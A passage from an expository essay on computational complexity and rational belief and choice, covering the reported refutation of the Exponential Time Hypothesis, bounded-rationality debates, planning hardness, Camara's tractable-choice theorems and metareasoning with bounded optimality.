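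Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. Kintali's proof gives a separate algorithm for each positive ε, running in about 2^(ε*n*) steps. This is enough because the original hypothesis requires a single constant that limits every algorithm, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out.

### What falls and what stands

Theorists had proved hundreds of results showing that, if ETH is true, a particular problem needs at least a certain amount of time. Those proofs are still valid, but now that ETH has failed, we can't learn anything about the problems from them. In 2010 Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued that a small treewidth is necessary, as well as sufficient, for fast exact inference in Bayesian networks. They proved that no algorithm could handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in subexponential time unless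 ETH failed. Its failure removes this argument against such an algorithm but doesn't show that one exists.

The theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby still hold, because NP-hardness does not depend on ETH. Liu's theorems, which rest on other assumptions, also hold. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that, as far as anyone knows, 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, so P might or might not equal NP.

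Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) addresses whether the failure of one popular conjecture should make us doubt P ≠ NP too. He drafted his answer about two years before the conjecture was refuted. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but he puts more weight on the fact that such an algorithm would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He had found no comparable support for two more precise conjectures about running times, which rested mostly on failed attempts to find faster algorithms. This is a reason to rely more on the coarse distinction between tractable and NP-hard problems than on exact exponents, though it does not prove either.

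Much of the finer theory can also be rebuilt on a weaker conjecture than ETH, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length *L* in 2^(*L*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with it because their exponents still grow faster than *n* raised to any fixed power below 1. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that most reductions from 3-SAT give nearly the same limits under this hypothesis as under ETH.

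Cooper's construction is such a reduction, and the network it produces grows only in proportion to the formula. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do exact inference on every network of treewidth *k* in 2^(*k*^0.99) times a polynomial number of steps. This partly replaces the 2010 result, but it is weaker because it concerns the hardest networks of each treewidth rather than every kind of network with large treewidth.

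The refutation also does not speed up every hard problem. It speeds up many that can be translated into 3-SAT with about as many variables as the original problem has parts. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples that may not benefit, such as problems whose solution must be a connected set of points. The natural way to express connectedness needs about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra log *n* factor cancels the gain.

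### A faster algorithm that nobody can use

The new exponent falls below *n* extremely slowly. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the ratio log log *n* / √log *n* is slightly above 1 for a formula with 1,000 variables, so there is no saving. With 2¹⁰⁰ variables, the ratio is still about 0.66.

The actual algorithms are much further from use, because no computer could store a formula large enough for them to do anything other than try every assignment. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the version with the stated running time tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The version in the main text tries every assignment until there are around 2 to the power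 of 10 billion variables.

Majdoddin made a similar calculation for Anthropic's algorithm, comparing it with the best existing methods. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, its advantage began at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, and Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables, and better constants will not bring it down to a practical size. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of algorithms that use the same plan have no advantage on general formulas below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, at least in a model that ignores the smaller terms in the running time.

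People solve large satisfiability problems every day. Practical solvers guess the values of variables one at a time and, when they reach a contradiction, add a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. They can still take exponential time on some formulas, but those that arise in practice often have enough structure for the solvers to succeed. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm behind the refutation will never outperform these solvers.

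A theorem about running time can therefore make updating look more or less practical for a bounded agent than it is. A landmark result in October 2026 did not speed up any inference that anyone can actually run, and NP-hardness does not prevent a solver from finishing a particular problem in a second. Whether updating is practical for a given agent depends on the size and structure of the problems it meets.

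### Should standards of belief take limits into account?

Philosophers disagree about what these difficulties mean for the norms. In a 2022 paper, Jennifer Carr defended ideal epistemology, the study of what a reasoner without computational limits would believe. She accepted that people cannot meet its standards, but objected that theories that allow for human limits have no principled way to decide which limits count. Theorists usually excuse people for having a small memory or thinking slowly, but not for being overconfident or using unreliable rules of thumb, although these are also facts about human minds. Carr argued that one could just as well draw the line elsewhere.

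Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, proposes to draw the line between limits that excuse and limits that don't at cognitive architecture, the parts of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity belongs to the architecture and so counts as an excuse. Overconfidence does not, because the same mind could have reasoned its way to a different belief. The proposal sorts Carr's examples as most people would. It is easier to apply to a computer with a known processor and memory than to a person, who can train or write things down. That blurs the line but doesn't make it arbitrary.

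Thorstad describes a weak and a strong version of the bounded view. On the weak version, ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible ways of assessing the same belief. On the strong version, which he prefers, there is only one kind of rationality and it takes limits into account, just as nobody is irrational for failing to lift a five-ton boulder. The weak version fits the distinction between a standard of evaluation and a decision procedure, and it is enough to show that a person need not calculate like an ideal Bayesian. If the strong version is right, the ideal is also the wrong standard for evaluating that person's beliefs. The complexity results don't settle whether it is the wrong standard, because they show only that the ideal is out of reach, which Carr already accepts.

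Lopez-Wild objects to both Thorstad's account and Carr's. On Thorstad's, whether your beliefs should obey the rules of probability depends on your abilities, so there is no general theory. On Carr's, everybody is irrational, and the ideal doesn't distinguish in any interesting way between a careful planner and someone who relies on tea leaves.

The second objection is hasty, because even an unreachable ideal can rank people who fall short of it. Julia Staffel, in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), measures how far an agent's beliefs are from the nearest coherent ones and argues that getting closer, in the right way, brings some of the benefits of coherence. The forecaster who gave rain 0.3, snow 0.3 and "rain or snow" 0.5 could lose £1 for certain on £10 bets. If she had given "rain or snow" 0.1, she would have been five times as far from coherence and could have lost £5. But this ranking covers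 only coherence, so someone who trusts tea leaves would rank top if their beliefs were perfectly coherent. Ranking that person lower also requires a standard for priors or for accuracy.

Lopez-Wild proposes keeping the Bayesian norms but requiring only what some computer program could do with unlimited time and memory. This limit is the same for everyone, so the theory stays general. It rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, which some Bayesians allow, in which each number has probability 0 although some number is certain to win. Lopez-Wild proves that no computable set of probabilities can have this form, and concludes that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities is true must equal the sum of their individual probabilities.

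Under this standard, people would not have to imitate Solomonoff's predictor, but they would still have to solve the problems in Cooper's and Liu's theorems, which are all computable given enough time. A theory in which a 36,500-year calculation counts as feasible is still an idealisation for most purposes.

Thorstad thinks that the most defensible Bayesian theory takes the limits of computation into account. Several cognitive scientists already do this by asking which behaviour, among those a given cognitive architecture can produce, would maximise expected utility. For example, someone deciding whether a distant tree is a pine might draw a few samples from memory instead of consulting everything they know. If 70 per cent of the relevant memories favour pine, the majority of 11 random draws will also favour it about 92 per cent of the time. This person violates conditionalization nearly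 every time, because they leave most of their evidence unused. They may still be following the best policy available to them. An observer could tell whether they should have drawn more samples only by knowing how much time and effort further draws would take.

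## How hard it is to compute the best choice

An agent with correct probabilities still has to find the option with the highest expected utility. For the cook with three possible acts, this takes a few multiplications. It can take far longer when each option combines many smaller, linked choices. An early choice may change the situation for later ones, or the value of one result may depend on the others.

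### Plans over time

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process. It lists the states the world can be in and the actions available. For each state and action, it gives a reward and the probability of each next state. In a fully observed problem, the agent always knows the current state.

Suppose a mechanic looks after a machine part with ten levels of wear and chooses each morning to run, service or replace it. A plan for 30 days specifies an action for every level on every day, so there are 3³⁰⁰ plans, a number with 144 digits. But the mechanic can find the best plan by working backwards from the last day, as Simon's house seller does. For each of the 300 combinations of day and level, the mechanic compares three actions, each with at most ten possible next levels, which takes about 9,000 multiplications in total.

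Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis analysed such problems in 1987. Fully observed planning is tractable, even without a final day if each step reduces the value of later rewards by a fixed percentage. But tractable here is relative to the number of states, which can be enormous. A workshop with sixty machines, each working or broken, has more than 10¹⁸ states, although its description may fit on a page. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning from such compact descriptions, with no limit on the number of steps, can take exponential time. His proof does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved conjecture.

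Hidden information makes even small problems hard. Suppose the mechanic cannot see the wear and learns only whether each day's product has a defect. The best action may depend on the whole record of defects, and after 30 days there are over a billion possible records. The mechanic can summarise a record as a posterior probability for each of the ten levels of wear, but different records usually give different probabilities.

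Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with only partial observations is PSPACE-hard, even with a deadline. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, so a fast method for these planning problems would prove that P = NP.

The best choice can be hard to compute even in a game with few states if the player can't see which state the game is in. Suppose a hidden die roll selects one clause of a logical formula. The player and a coin then take turns setting the variables to true or false, and the player wins if the selected clause ends up true. A player who knew the clause would only have to watch its three variables, but one who doesn't can be sure of winning only with a strategy that makes every clause true, however the coin falls. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard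 PSPACE-complete problem. A formula with 60 variables and 200 clauses gives a game with only about 24,000 states, since a state records just the selected clause, which variable is set next and whether the clause is true yet.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that when there is no deadline, no algorithm can determine, for every partly observed problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Discounting later rewards helps if the agent will accept an approximate answer. If the weight given to rewards falls by 10 per cent with each step, everything after the first 44 steps carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight. The agent can then ignore those later steps, but planning the first 44 can still be very slow.

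All these theorems assume that the agent knows the model exactly, and the hardness results concern the hardest problems of each type. The mechanic might still do well with a simple rule, such as replacing the part after two defects in a week.

### Many decisions at once

Linked decisions can be hard even if the agent makes them all at once and nothing is hidden. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studied agents such as a shopper facing hundreds of products or an investor facing dozens of assets. The agent chooses from a product menu, which has a separate list of options for each decision and lets the agent pick any option from each list. Each option is a gamble that pays between 0 and 1 depending on the state of the world, and the gambles can be correlated because they all depend on the same state. A menu of sixty decisions with two options each may fit on a few pages,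 but it offers 2⁶⁰ combinations.

The menu lists every payoff and probability explicitly, whereas the agent in Liu's theorems has to work out what a signal means. Camara's example of the kind of obscurity that the model excludes is a holding company that says only that its profits will be high if a particular travelling salesman problem has a short enough route.

The results concern three properties of an agent's choices:

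- *Rational* choices maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function of the payoffs. This is an as-if representation. The triviality objection does not apply, because utility may depend only on the payoffs.
- *Tractable* choices are those that some algorithm can make from every menu, in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description.
- *Symmetric* choices do not depend on which decision a payoff comes from. This is plausible for income from different assets, but not for bread and shoes.

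The tractability axiom constrains the whole pattern of choices. It cannot rule out any choice from a single menu, because an algorithm could store the answer to that menu. It is also lenient, since it permits calculations that take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps.

In *Tractable Choice*, a 2023 summary, Camara says the argument holds even though people are not computers. If someone could reliably make choices that the model classes as intractable, we could use that person to solve problems that computer scientists have worked on for decades without success.

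### Why risk aversion is hard to act on

Camara proves (Theorem 1) that, if P ≠ NP, choices with all three properties must maximise a sum with one term per decision, *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … An agent with such a utility function can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

If an investor cares only about total income, the utility function can be a sum of this kind only if it is a straight line, which makes the investor indifferent to risk. But economic models commonly assume investors who dislike risk and care about their total wealth. The theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can make such an investor's choices from every menu in polynomial time.

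Bracketing goes wrong when one gamble can be used to insure against another. In one of Camara's examples, a shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. She chooses whether to get an apple if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, then makes the same choice for an orange, using the same coin toss. Choosing heads for the apple and tails for the orange guarantees her a piece of fruit. But each option considered alone gives her an even chance of fruit, so if she brackets, she may choose heads for both and get nothing half the time.

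The proof of Theorem 1 shows that such a shopper could solve MAX 2-SAT, the problem of making as many clauses as possible true when each clause has two parts, such as "*x* or not *y*". For the three clauses "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*", the menu has three equally likely states, one for each clause. The choice of apple gamble represents whether *x* is true or false, and the choice of orange gamble does the same for *y*. Each gamble delivers fruit in the states whose clause it makes true.

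| Option | "*x* or *y*" | "*x* or not *y*" | "not *x* or not *y*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, *x* true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple, *x* false | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Orange, *y* true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange, *y* false | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shopper gets fruit in a state exactly when the clause for that state is true. Her expected utility is therefore the share of true clauses, which is 1 for "*x* true, *y* false" and 2/3 for each of the other three combinations. A menu with sixty variables and several hundred clauses is still short. A shopper who always found the best combination would be solving MAX 2-SAT, which Michael Garey, David Johnson and Larry Stockmeyer proved NP-hard in 1976.

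A variant of the construction works for an investor whose utility is the square root of total income. It divides the state for the clause "*x* or *y*" into three equally likely parts. In part 1, "*x* false" and "*y* false" pay £0.343 each. In part 2, "*x* true" and "*y* false" pay £1 each, and in part 3, "*x* false" and "*y* true" pay £1 each.

| Choice | Income in part 1 | Income in part 2 | Income in part 3 | Expected utility |
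|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| *x* true, *y* false | 0.343 | 2 | 0 | 0.667 |
| *x* false, *y* true | 0.343 | 0 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Both false | 0.686 | 1 | 1 | 0.943 |

The investor's expected utility is the same in all three cases that make the clause true, and higher if the clause is false. The best portfolio therefore makes as few clauses true as possible. Rajeev Kohli and two co-authors proved in 1994 that this problem, MIN 2-SAT, is also NP-hard. Camara shows how to build a similar menu for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum.

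Conversely, if utility is a sum of terms that are each quick to compute, bracketing finds the best combination on any product menu. It may fail on other menus. For example, a shopper with a fixed budget cannot choose each item separately, and finding the best set of items within the budget is NP-hard even when the items' utilities add up.

### Preferences that are not symmetric

Theorem 2 drops the symmetry condition. Its requirement can be shown in a diagram with a dot for each decision and a line between two dots if the value of one result depends on the other. In an example from Camara, a person chooses where to live and which products to buy. Snow boots and petrol have little to do with each other, but the value of each depends on the city, so every line leads to the dot for the city. The person can work out the best purchases for each city, one product at a time, and then compare the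 cities. With 10 cities and 50 yes-or-no purchases, this takes 1,000 small evaluations instead of about 10¹⁶ large ones. Camara calls this type of method dynamic choice bracketing.

According to Theorem 2, choices can be both rational and tractable only if the diagram is sparse, meaning that its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all joined to one another, that one can produce by deleting dots and merging joined ones.

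The theorem assumes a non-uniform version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Camara's version says that no subexponential algorithm solves 3-SAT, even with advice, which is a hint of limited length prepared for all inputs of a given size. "Non-uniform" means that such advice is allowed. The assumption is false, because Anthropic's subexponential algorithm works without advice. The proof of Theorem 2 therefore no longer establishes its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The same problem affects the other results that assumed the hypothesis.

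Camara's Corollary 1 still gives a weaker limit, assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, even with advice of polynomial length. Under this assumption, the Hadwiger number cannot grow as fast as any fixed positive power of the number of decisions, such as its tenth root.

Theorem 3 is meant to state the converse, that dynamic choice bracketing finds the best combination in polynomial time whenever the Hadwiger number grows slowly enough. This seems to be wrong as stated. For example, a planner may put kiosks on certain points of a triangular grid, where each kiosk adds 1 to the total value and each pair of neighbouring kiosks subtracts 1. Because the grid can be drawn without any lines crossing, its Hadwiger number is at most 4. But the planner has to find the largest set of permitted points in which no two are neighbours, which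 is NP-hard. A small treewidth makes this kind of calculation fast, as in Bayesian networks, but large grids have a large treewidth. The other theorems do not rely on this converse.

### A goal that coherent agents serve badly

An agent with an intractable goal can keep its choices consistent with the axioms by maximising an easier utility function, or it can break the axioms and aim for a good approximation. Camara's Theorem 4 compares the two approaches by their approximation ratio, the share of the best achievable expected utility that each guarantees on every menu.

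Suppose an investor faces 98 decisions and has a utility equal to the square root of total income. There are 100 equally likely states. Each decision is between an "own" option, which pays £1 in one state reserved for that decision, and a "shared" option, which pays £1 in states 99 and 100.

An investor who evaluates each decision separately takes the shared option every time, because it offers a 2 per cent chance of £1 and the alternative offers only a 1 per cent chance. The investor then receives a total of £98 in each of two states and nothing in the other 98, so the expected utility is 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.198.

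A greedy investor makes the decisions in order, each time taking the option that adds most to expected utility given her earlier choices and ignoring later decisions. For the first decision, the shared option adds 0.02 × √1 = 0.02 and the own option adds 0.01, so she takes the shared one. For the second, another shared option would add only 0.02 × (√2 − √1) ≈ 0.0083, while the own option still adds 0.01, so she takes the own option. She does the same in all later decisions for the same reason. Her expected utility is 0.02 + 97 × 0.01 = 0.99.

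No combination does better. With *k* shared options, where *k* is at least 1, expected utility is 0.02√*k* + 0.01(98 − *k*).

| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No shared options | 98 × 0.01 | 0.980 |
| 1 shared, 97 own (greedy) | 0.02 + 0.97 | 0.990 |
| 2 shared, 96 own | 0.0283 + 0.96 | 0.988 |
| 98 shared (separate evaluation) | 0.02 × √98 | 0.198 |

Separate evaluation achieves 20 per cent of the optimum. In the same construction with 9,998 decisions and 10,000 states, it achieves 2 per cent, and the share tends to zero as the number of decisions grows.

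Theorem 4 extends this to every tractable agent that obeys the axioms, whatever utility function its choices reveal. That function cannot link too many decisions, or the agent could solve MAX 2-SAT. With few links, we can colour the dots in the diagram with few colours so that no two joined dots share a colour. One colour must then cover a large group of decisions, which the agent evaluates separately from one another. We offer it the gambles from the example on those decisions and nothing on the rest.

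The greedy rule guarantees at least half of the optimum for any goal that never falls as income rises and has diminishing returns. Each greedy choice can lower the highest expected utility the investor could still reach, but by no more than the choice itself adds. The option she passed over would have added no more than the one she chose and, because of diminishing returns, would not add more later. Over all the steps, she therefore falls short of the optimum by no more than the expected utility she ends up with.

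A greedy investor can lose expected utility. Suppose her utility is the square root of her winnings, and a coin has a 51 per cent chance of landing heads. She is first offered £1 on heads or £1 on tails, and then only £1 on heads, with both bets settled by the same toss. Choosing greedily, she takes heads both times, which gives an expected utility of 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72. Taking tails and then heads would guarantee her £1, for a utility of 1.

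The greedy rule breaks the continuity axiom, because no improvement in later decisions can make up for even the slightest loss in an earlier one. But Theorem 4 does not depend on continuity alone. An investor can run the greedy rule alongside any tractable rule that obeys the axioms, calculate the expected utility of each result, and keep the better one. This combined rule is also tractable and guarantees half of the optimum. It never does worse than the rule that obeys the axioms, and does better on some menus, but no utility function represents its choices.

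If NP is not contained in P/poly, the usual coherence argument is reversed for goals like the investor's, because every tractable rule that obeys the axioms is dominated by a tractable rule that violates them.

### What each theorem assumes

| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1: symmetric, tractable choices that obey the axioms bracket narrowly | P ≠ NP | Open |
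| Theorem 2: without symmetry, the links must be sparse | Non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption refuted |
| Theorem 4, first part: tractable agents that obey the axioms guarantee a vanishing share | NP is not contained in P/poly | Open |
| Theorem 4, second part: the greedy rule guarantees half | None | Proved |

Most experts expect the two open assumptions to hold. Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow still believes that P ≠ NP, but writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if NP were contained in P/poly, a large hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse.

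The proof of Theorem 4 cites Theorem 2, which would make it depend on the refuted hypothesis, but this gap is easy to repair because Corollary 1 is enough. The Hadwiger number does not grow as fast as any fixed power of the number of decisions, so there are arbitrarily large numbers of decisions at which the diagram has few links and the agent's guaranteed share is tiny. The share cannot rise as decisions are added, since a long menu can contain a short one with nothing at stake in the remaining decisions, so it tends to zero. Only the exact rate in the paper needs Theorem 2.

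The public draft dates from November 2021, well before the refutation. Camara lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy* and made the same main claims in the abstract of a 2024 talk.

### Does this count against expected utility?

A defender of expected utility can reply that expected utility is the standard by which the greedy rule does better. The figures 0.198 and 0.99 are expected utilities, and an agent without a definite utility function would have no optimum to achieve half of. The greedy investor also calculates two expected utilities for each decision, or 196 in the example. This reply is correct. Theorem 4 doesn't challenge expected utility as a standard of evaluation, and it supports using that standard to design agents. But it counts against inferring that a well-designed agent will choose as if it maximised some utility function. Camara takes much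 the same position, recommending that agents approximately maximise what they really care about rather than exactly maximise something else.

Like Liu's percentages, the approximation ratio depends on where the utility scale starts. Camara sets the utility of no income to zero. If we set it to 10 instead, separate evaluation achieves 10.198 out of 10.99, or 93 per cent of the optimum. The domination result holds on any scale because it compares the rules menu by menu.

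Approximation has limits too. For the shopper who can eat only one piece of fruit, Camara describes a randomised method that guarantees, on average, 1 − 1/*e* of the optimum, or about 63 per cent. A theorem Uriel Feige proved in 1998 implies that no tractable deterministic method can guarantee more unless P = NP. Feige's problem is to choose a fixed number of sets that together cover as many points as possible. The shopper's problem is the same when every decision offers the same list of gambles. Each point is then a state, and each set contains the states in which a particular gamble delivers fruit.

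The main practical objection is that these guarantees concern the worst menu. The 98 gambles lead anyone who ignores correlation to choose badly. If the same gambles paid off independently, with chances of 2 per cent and 1 per cent, taking the 2 per cent option every time would be best, with an expected utility of about 1.25 against 0.76 for the other option. A bracketing investor who mostly meets independent gambles may therefore do well, and would gain more from checking for shared risks than from a better algorithm.

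Camara replies with an imaginary algorithm that solves 99 per cent of problems in a minute and takes a year on the rest. A sensible person would run it for a minute and, if it had not finished, stop it and choose something reasonable. That method is tractable, because it always finishes in time, but it does not satisfy the axioms, which require the best choice from every menu. So anyone who thinks the worst case is unimportant should relax the definition of rationality rather than that of tractability.

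This is a good answer to someone who wants to keep the axioms as strict requirements, but it doesn't help estimate how often a real agent will meet a hard menu. Fortnow points out in the same post that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". In an earlier post on the blog Computational Complexity, he wrote that he was running out of practical problems that still seemed to need P = NP, apart from codebreaking. Some hard instances do affect people. Bossaerts (2026) reports in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* that human performance appears to follow theoretical measures of an instance's difficulty.

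In a 2011 paper that Camara discusses, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman considered shoppers who choose goods within a budget, without risk. They proved that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a tractable one does too, so an economist who sees only such a record can't conclude that the shopper has solved a hard problem. Theorem 1 is stronger because it covers the choices the agent would make from every possible menu, including risky menus it has never faced.

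## Expected utility with the cost of thinking counted

Defenders of expected utility have an obvious reply to the hardness results. Searching for the best option uses time and effort, so an agent that searches too long isn't maximising its expected utility. On this view the agent should still maximise expected utility, but it should count each computation as an act that can itself raise or lower utility.

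The idea goes back at least to 1952, when I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem on free information, wrote that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" (quoted in Halpern and Pass, 2011, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*). In 1971 Good called ordinary expected utility maximisation Type I rationality and defined Type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

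### The value of one more minute

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a rule for choosing computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from carrying it out and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts. If the agent will act straight after computation *c*, the value is

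VOC(*c*) = E[maxₐ EU(*a* | result of *c*)] − maxₐ EU(*a*) − cost(*c*).

The first term is the expected utility of whichever act looks best once the agent has the result, averaged over the possible results. The second is the expected utility of acting now.

Suppose a driver wants to arrive as early as possible. The motorway takes 58 minutes. A back road takes either 50 or 70, and the driver could work out which from the distances and speed limits on their map. The driver has not done this and thinks the two times equally likely, so the back road's expected time is 60 minutes. If the driver chooses without doing the calculation, they should take the motorway.

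A rough sum takes one minute and gives the right total 95 per cent of the time. If the sum gives 50 minutes, the back road's expected time falls to 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 70 = 51 minutes, and the driver takes it. If the sum gives 70, the driver takes the motorway. The average over the two results is 54.5 minutes, a saving of 3.5. After subtracting the minute spent thinking, the rough sum is worth 2.5 minutes.

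A second minute of calculation would make the total exact. If the rough answer was 50, the driver has a 5 per cent chance of finding a mistake and saving 12 minutes by switching to the motorway, an average saving of 0.6 minutes. If the rough answer was 70, the driver has a 5 per cent chance of saving 8 minutes, an average of 0.4. Both averages are less than the minute spent calculating, so the driver should set off after the first minute. No other calculation lasting a minute or more could be worthwhile either, because none can improve on an exact answer.

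Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early. *Selecting Computations* (2012) analyses programs that compare options by running simulations, each of which succeeds or fails. A game program might have to choose between a move that wins half the time and another whose chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The program simulates a game with the second move and wins, which raises its estimate for that move to 2/3. One more simulation can't improve the choice, because a loss would lower the estimate only to 1/2, which is no worse than the first move. But two losses in a row (probability 1/6) would lower it to 2/5, and switching to the first move would then raise the chance of winning by 0.1. The program could therefore plan to run one more simulation, and another only if it loses that one. On average, this plan gains 1/60 of a win and takes 4/3 simulations,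 so it is worthwhile if each simulation uses computing time worth less than 1/80 of a win.

### Planning what to think about

To choose computations perfectly, an agent has to solve a Markov decision process in which the states are its possible beliefs and the actions are computations. This problem can be harder than the original decision.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot facing a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object makes a sound on landing, and whether there is a way round the gap. With time for one test, it should check whether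 it is indoors, because only that test can identify the gap on its own. With time for two, it should start by dropping an object, which gives an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts by checking whether it is indoors. The best first test depends on how many tests the robot has time for, so it has to plan them together.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that such planning is PSPACE-hard in general, and the same result applies when the tests are computations. Dividing thinking time among several problems is NP-complete, even for an agent that can predict exactly what each extra minute will achieve. Dividing the time becomes tractable if extra time always brings diminishing returns, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they achieve nothing during a set-up phase. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that the metareasoning policies that decision theory recommends are not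 always feasible, though they do not mean this as an argument against metareasoning.

### Choosing a program instead of a thought

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that Type II rationality leaves out the time an agent spends choosing its computations. They propose bounded optimality, which applies to whole programs. Someone first specifies a machine *M*, a set of environments with probabilities *p*(*E*), and a utility function. The bounded-optimal program is then the one that maximises

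Σ *p*(*E*) × V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

over all programs *l* that the machine can run, where V is the utility of everything that happens when *M* runs *l* in environment *E*. Thinking needs no separate price, because any time the program spends on it, including thinking about thinking, affects what happens.

A chess program that searched to the end of the game would find perfect moves, but it would lose every game by running out of time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. Bounded optimality means running such a program, so it never requires a machine to do something it can't, though nobody knows which chess program is the best one.

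Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that sorts letters by reading the addresses. Suppose, for example, that a quick method sorts 50 per cent of letters correctly and takes 2 seconds, while a slow one sorts 90 per cent correctly and takes 5. If there is a deadline, the machine uses the answer from the best method it has completed by then. If there is none, it runs its whole program. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1.

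| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | No deadline, but each second costs 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| Slow only | **0.90** | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.50 | **0.52** | −0.15 |

Each program is best in one environment. With the uncertain deadline, running both methods gives the quick answer if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and the slow answer if it falls later. The expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.52. In Russell and Subramanian's simulations, the best sequence of methods did about 7 per cent better than the best single method on the same hardware when around six letters arrived per minute.

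None of the three programs calculates an expected utility. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, as a statement of the problem the designer has to solve. They allow programs to contain a copy of the function but do not require it.

A designer who doesn't know the deadline can compensate with a faster machine and a program that runs the best method for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. The program finishes the 8-second method after at most 15 seconds. If the machine is four times as fast, then by the true deadline the program will always have finished a method at least as good as the best one for that deadline on the original machine.

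### Programs with a price

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish two ways to model an agent's computational limits, both first developed by game theorists. One lowers the agent's utility as it computes more, and the other sets a fixed limit on its computation.

Halpern and Pass take the first approach. Their agent chooses the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a program, with the highest expected utility, where utility depends on the program's output and complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program size, or how hard the program is to find. In one example, an agent wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. If the agent thinks both answers are equally likely, guessing is worth $0 on average, so it should pass unless finding the answer costs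 less than $999.

In this model, information that only makes a computation easier also has value. Suppose a secret worth $1 million is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, and there is time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. The chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth roughly 95 cents. Someone who learns the first 20 digits can try every remaining combination and is certain to open the safe, so those digits are worth almost $1 million. The standard way of calculating the value of information gives them a value of zero, because they reveal nothing about the secret itself.

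To get these results, Halpern and Pass have to drop the assumption of logical omniscience. Their agent can assign a positive probability to a composite number being prime, or to a program finishing sooner than it will. The timing of the choice also matters, because if the agent picks a program after seeing the number, one of the available programs prints the right answer in a single step. The hard part is then knowing which program to pick.

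Halpern and Pass acknowledge that an agent needs computation to work out how likely a program is to finish within 10,000 steps. They suggest letting the agent start with a set of probabilities and narrow it down, but then "optimal" needs a new definition. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) raises the same difficulty and suggests also counting the computation agents use to think up new options, as a chess player does when looking for interesting moves.

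### Resource-rational analysis

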